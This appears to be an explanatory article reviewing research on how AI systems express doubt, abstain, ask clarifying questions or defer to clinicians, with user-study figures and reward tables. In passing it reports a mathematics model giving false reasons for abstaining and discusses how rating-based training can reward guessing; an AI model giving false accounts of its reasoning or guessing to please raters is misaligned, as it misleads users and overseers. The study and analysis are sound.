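Trusting an AI less helps a user when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at the two cases separately. These are the shares of correct answers that participants gave in the two groups that saw doubts:

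| | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person expressions of doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. They therefore improve accuracy on average if the AI's answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right, since 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) = 0.74. For impersonal expressions of doubt, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

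The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The benefit came from making people more careful with an AI that was wrong half the time. Random doubts about a system that is right 95% of the time would probably do more harm than good. A system that expressed doubt mainly about its wrong answers should help more than this one did, but the experiment didn't test that.

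The AI's accuracy matters even more than its wording. Seeing answers in which the AI expressed no doubt raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. On questions like these, an AI would have to be right about 75% of the time for people to do better with it than without it.

The exact wording also affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often they did so after different opening phrases, including 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "sure" had very different effects, so a developer who maps a model's confidence onto ordinary phrases has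 to test how people read them.

### A wrong answer or none

Unlike an answer that expresses doubt, an abstention gives the user no answer to use. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The AI declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and in some groups it gave a reason for declining. Of the remaining replies, half were right and half were wrong.

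People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with abstentions. On a scale of 1 to 5, right answers scored about 3.8 and wrong ones about 3.0 (calculated from the published averages), while abstentions without a reason scored about 1.2. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with no answer even though they rated the wrong answers 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones on another five-point scale.

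The experiment is good evidence that people dislike abstentions, but weaker evidence that they would choose a wrong answer in practice. Nobody had to act on a reply or face the consequences of a mistake. Participants also weren't told which answers were wrong, so a wrong answer may have scored 3.0 because many people thought it might be right. Mathematicians who have to find the error in a false proof have a much clearer reason to prefer no answer.

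A few abstentions did little to lower people's opinion of the AI as a whole. Ratings of its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups. Average satisfaction with the 18 replies was slightly lower when the AI declined two questions and gave reasons (3.21 against 3.38). The two abstentions alone account for this drop, since the average would have been 3.22 if they had scored 1.91 and the other 16 replies had scored 3.38.

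Nahar and colleagues had also expected that declining some questions might make an AI seem more selective, and so make people trust its other answers more. They found no such effect, and concluded that users do not automatically recognise caution as good judgement. The experiment gives little support to this conclusion, because the AI's abstentions replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Half of the answers it gave were wrong in every group, so participants were correct not to rate them more highly when the AI sometimes declined.

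A fairer test would compare an AI that gives nine right answers and nine wrong ones with one that gives nine right answers and five wrong ones and declines to answer four times. The second AI's answers would be right 64% of the time instead of 50%. Participants would also need to find out which answers were right, as people sometimes do in ordinary use, because otherwise they would be unlikely to notice the improvement.

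### How ratings could teach a model to guess

Many developers train chatbots on human ratings. People score or compare replies, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of reply they prefer. Nahar and colleagues argue that if raters prefer a wrong answer to an abstention, this training will teach models to guess. The argument is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it.

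In the Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, however, training on preferences improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The effect of ratings therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are told to look for. The participants in the experiment rated their satisfaction separately from accuracy, but a developer can tell raters to check the facts and mark down invented answers.

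Developers' guidance ranks these outcomes differently than the participants did. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged one, and ranked a confident wrong answer last. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, avoid sounding more confident than it is, and tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

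These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not always how the models do behave. If a company trained a model on the satisfaction scores from this experiment, the model would become less likely to behave as either document describes. The company could avoid this by collecting separate ratings for accuracy and satisfaction and giving accuracy priority when the two conflict.

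### Giving a reason

People accept an abstention more readily if it comes with a reason, at least when abstentions are rare. In the groups where the AI declined two of the 18 questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. Where it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even at 1.91, people were much less satisfied with an explained abstention than with a wrong answer.

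The AI gave its reason in half a sentence, saying either that it had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The researchers assigned these reasons without regard to whether they were true, so a reason can make people more satisfied without giving them accurate information. This is a problem for developers who judge explanations by user ratings, because a model can give false reasons for abstaining, as the mathematics model trained by Arora and colleagues did.

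A reason for declining is useful if the user can tell from it what to do next. In AbstentionBench's sick dog example, the owner can respond to "I need the dog's weight" by supplying it in one message, but wouldn't know from "I can't answer that" what was missing.

### Training a model to say what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to abstain and identify what information is missing. In one of their examples, the task is to find x² + y, given an equation for x but no information about y. The right response is to abstain and point out that y is undefined. Assuming a value for y means inventing an answer, and abstaining but citing a problem with x doesn't help either.

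The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and first trained it on about 4,600 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards, leaving aside a further point for correct formatting:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", problem not identified | −1 | 0.3 |
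| "I don't know", problem correctly identified | −1 | 1 |

A second model decided whether the explanation matched a reference. The results on about 2,900 test questions were:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and identified the problem | Abstained on answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
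| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9% | 30.7% | 11.5% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1 abstained more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and so identified the problem in more of the unanswerable questions. When the models did abstain, DeepSeek-R1 identified the problem 89% of the time and Abstain-R1 81%. Abstain-R1 also declined a fifth of the answerable questions, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's share.

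Much of the improvement was possible without training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original 3-billion-parameter model identified the problem in 44.4% of unanswerable questions. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 60.1%, higher than Abstain-R1. A version of Abstain-R1 trained without the extra reward for a correct explanation reached 50.2%, about 5 points lower than the version trained with it.

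The gains were also much smaller on unfamiliar tests. On the researchers' own test, built mostly from the same collections of questions as the worked examples, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 59 points. It rose by only 9 and 10 points on two other tests that the model had not seen in training.

Abstain-R1's rewards do not teach it to recognise problems that are too hard for it. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that cannot find the answer still does better by guessing. Suppose the model estimates a probability u that a question is unanswerable, and has no chance of finding the answer if there is one. Guessing scores 0. Abstaining with a correct explanation scores u − (1 − u) on average, which is positive only if u is above 50%. A developer who wants the model to decline hard questions too would have to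 make a wrong answer score lower than an abstention.

Nobody asked users whether the explanations helped. One language model judged the explanations during training, and another, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged them in the test. The reference explanations came from DeepSeek-V3, so a correct explanation that differed from the reference might have counted as wrong.

### Asking a question first

Instead of abstaining, an assistant can ask for the information it needs and then answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such clarifying questions affect the way people check the answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with three firm requirements for each. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

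For example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it personally, then recommended a lock that suited this preference but would take two weeks to arrive, even though the deadline was still visible beside the chat.

| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
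| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. Their acceptance of faulty recommendations rose by 13 percentage points and their acceptance of correct ones by 15. They became more willing to accept any recommendation, but hardly better or worse at telling good ones from bad. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the effect.

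The effect was strongest when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted the faulty recommendation in that case, compared with 43% when the fault was in another part. Being asked about installation, for example, apparently reassured people about the installation date as well.

Some of the extra acceptance may have come from better recommendations rather than from the questions themselves. Participants who answered the questions received recommendations that matched their preferences, while the others received a random option. Zheng and colleagues could separate the two causes by asking a third group the same questions and ignoring the answers.

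The assistant in this experiment could also have made a valid recommendation without asking anything. When a necessary fact is missing, as with the dog's weight, an assistant that doesn't ask can only guess or abstain. The experiment is therefore a poor reason to avoid clarifying questions in such cases. It does support having the assistant list the user's firm requirements beside its answer and show how the answer meets each one, so that the user notices if a two-week delivery would miss a one-week deadline.

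### Handing a case to a clinician

When users have an expert available, the system can pass difficult cases to that person. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, does this with medical images. It uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model, without examining the image itself, to decide whether to accept the model's result or defer to a clinician. It learns when to defer from past cases that include the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

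A simple confidence threshold depends only on how likely the model is to be right, while a deferral system must also account for whether the clinician would do better. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right on one image and the clinician has a 98% chance, while on a second image the model has a 70% chance and the clinician 60%. A 90% threshold would accept the model's result on the first image and send the second to the clinician. If only accuracy mattered, the clinician should read the first image and the model should read the second.

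In British breast cancer screening, two specialists usually read each mammogram, and further review settles disagreements. On a large set of past mammograms, CoDoC wrongly flagged 25% fewer healthy women than this process did, without missing a larger share of cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

These results show what would have happened if the clinicians had read the deferred images as they had read them before, but in practice they may read them differently. A specialist who sees only the cases that a computer defers will see more cancers and fewer obviously normal images, and knowing why a case was deferred could change how the specialist reads it. Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical.

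Clinicians could also save less time than expected. If they read only 34% as many images but each takes twice as long because it is harder, their reading time falls by 32%, not 66%. A prospective trial, which would follow new patients while clinicians used the system, could measure the time saved directly.

A later system applies the same idea to liver scarring. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, it reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. This difference supports comparing the model with the clinician instead of using one threshold for every patient. But the figures come from test sets, including two from outside sources, so they also don't show how clinicians would behave.

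### Extra work and uneven effects

Abstention leaves more work for people even when no clinician is involved. In the medical question experiment, Kim and colleagues found that participants in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. In the impersonal group, expressions of doubt raised the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. The extra time is useful when the system's answer is wrong, but a needless abstention wastes the user's time even if they eventually find the answer.

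A system may also defer some groups of patients more often than others. Suppose a screening system defers 30% of cases in a group that makes up 90% of its patients, and 70% in the remaining group, for which the model had less training data. It defers 34% of cases overall, the same share as in the example above. If deferral means waiting another two weeks, patients in the smaller group are more than twice as likely to wait. If it means a more accurate reading, they may benefit.

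Deferring too few patients from a group could be more dangerous than deferring too many. This may happen when a model is confident but wrong about patients unlike those in its training data. A hospital could not detect either problem from the overall false-positive rate and workload. It would need the deferral rate, the waiting time and both kinds of error for each group, with enough patients in the smaller groups to make the figures reliable.

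Users also differ in how they react to abstention. Nahar and colleagues measured how strongly each participant preferred definite answers to uncertainty. Participants with a strong preference rated the AI that never declined 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the AIs that sometimes declined. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The people most likely to dislike a cautious system may therefore be among those who most need one.

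If people switch to a less careful tool when a system declines a question, much of the benefit of declining disappears. Suppose a system declines 20 questions and would have got 12 of them wrong. If its user takes all 20 to another chatbot that gets half of them wrong, declining prevents two errors instead of 12. If the user takes them to an expert who gets one wrong, it prevents 11.

The evidence on whether people switch to a rival when a chatbot expresses doubt or abstains is indirect, because neither experiment offered one. First-person expressions of doubt lowered people's desire to use the AI search engine from 3.25 to 2.91. Outright abstentions in the later experiment caused no significant drop in overall ratings, which included willingness to use the AI again. To test switching directly, researchers could give participants both a cautious and a less cautious assistant, pay them for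 correct decisions, and record where they go after an abstention. They could then vary whether the cautious assistant gives no explanation, names the missing fact, offers the part of the answer it is sure of, or refers the user to a suitable expert.
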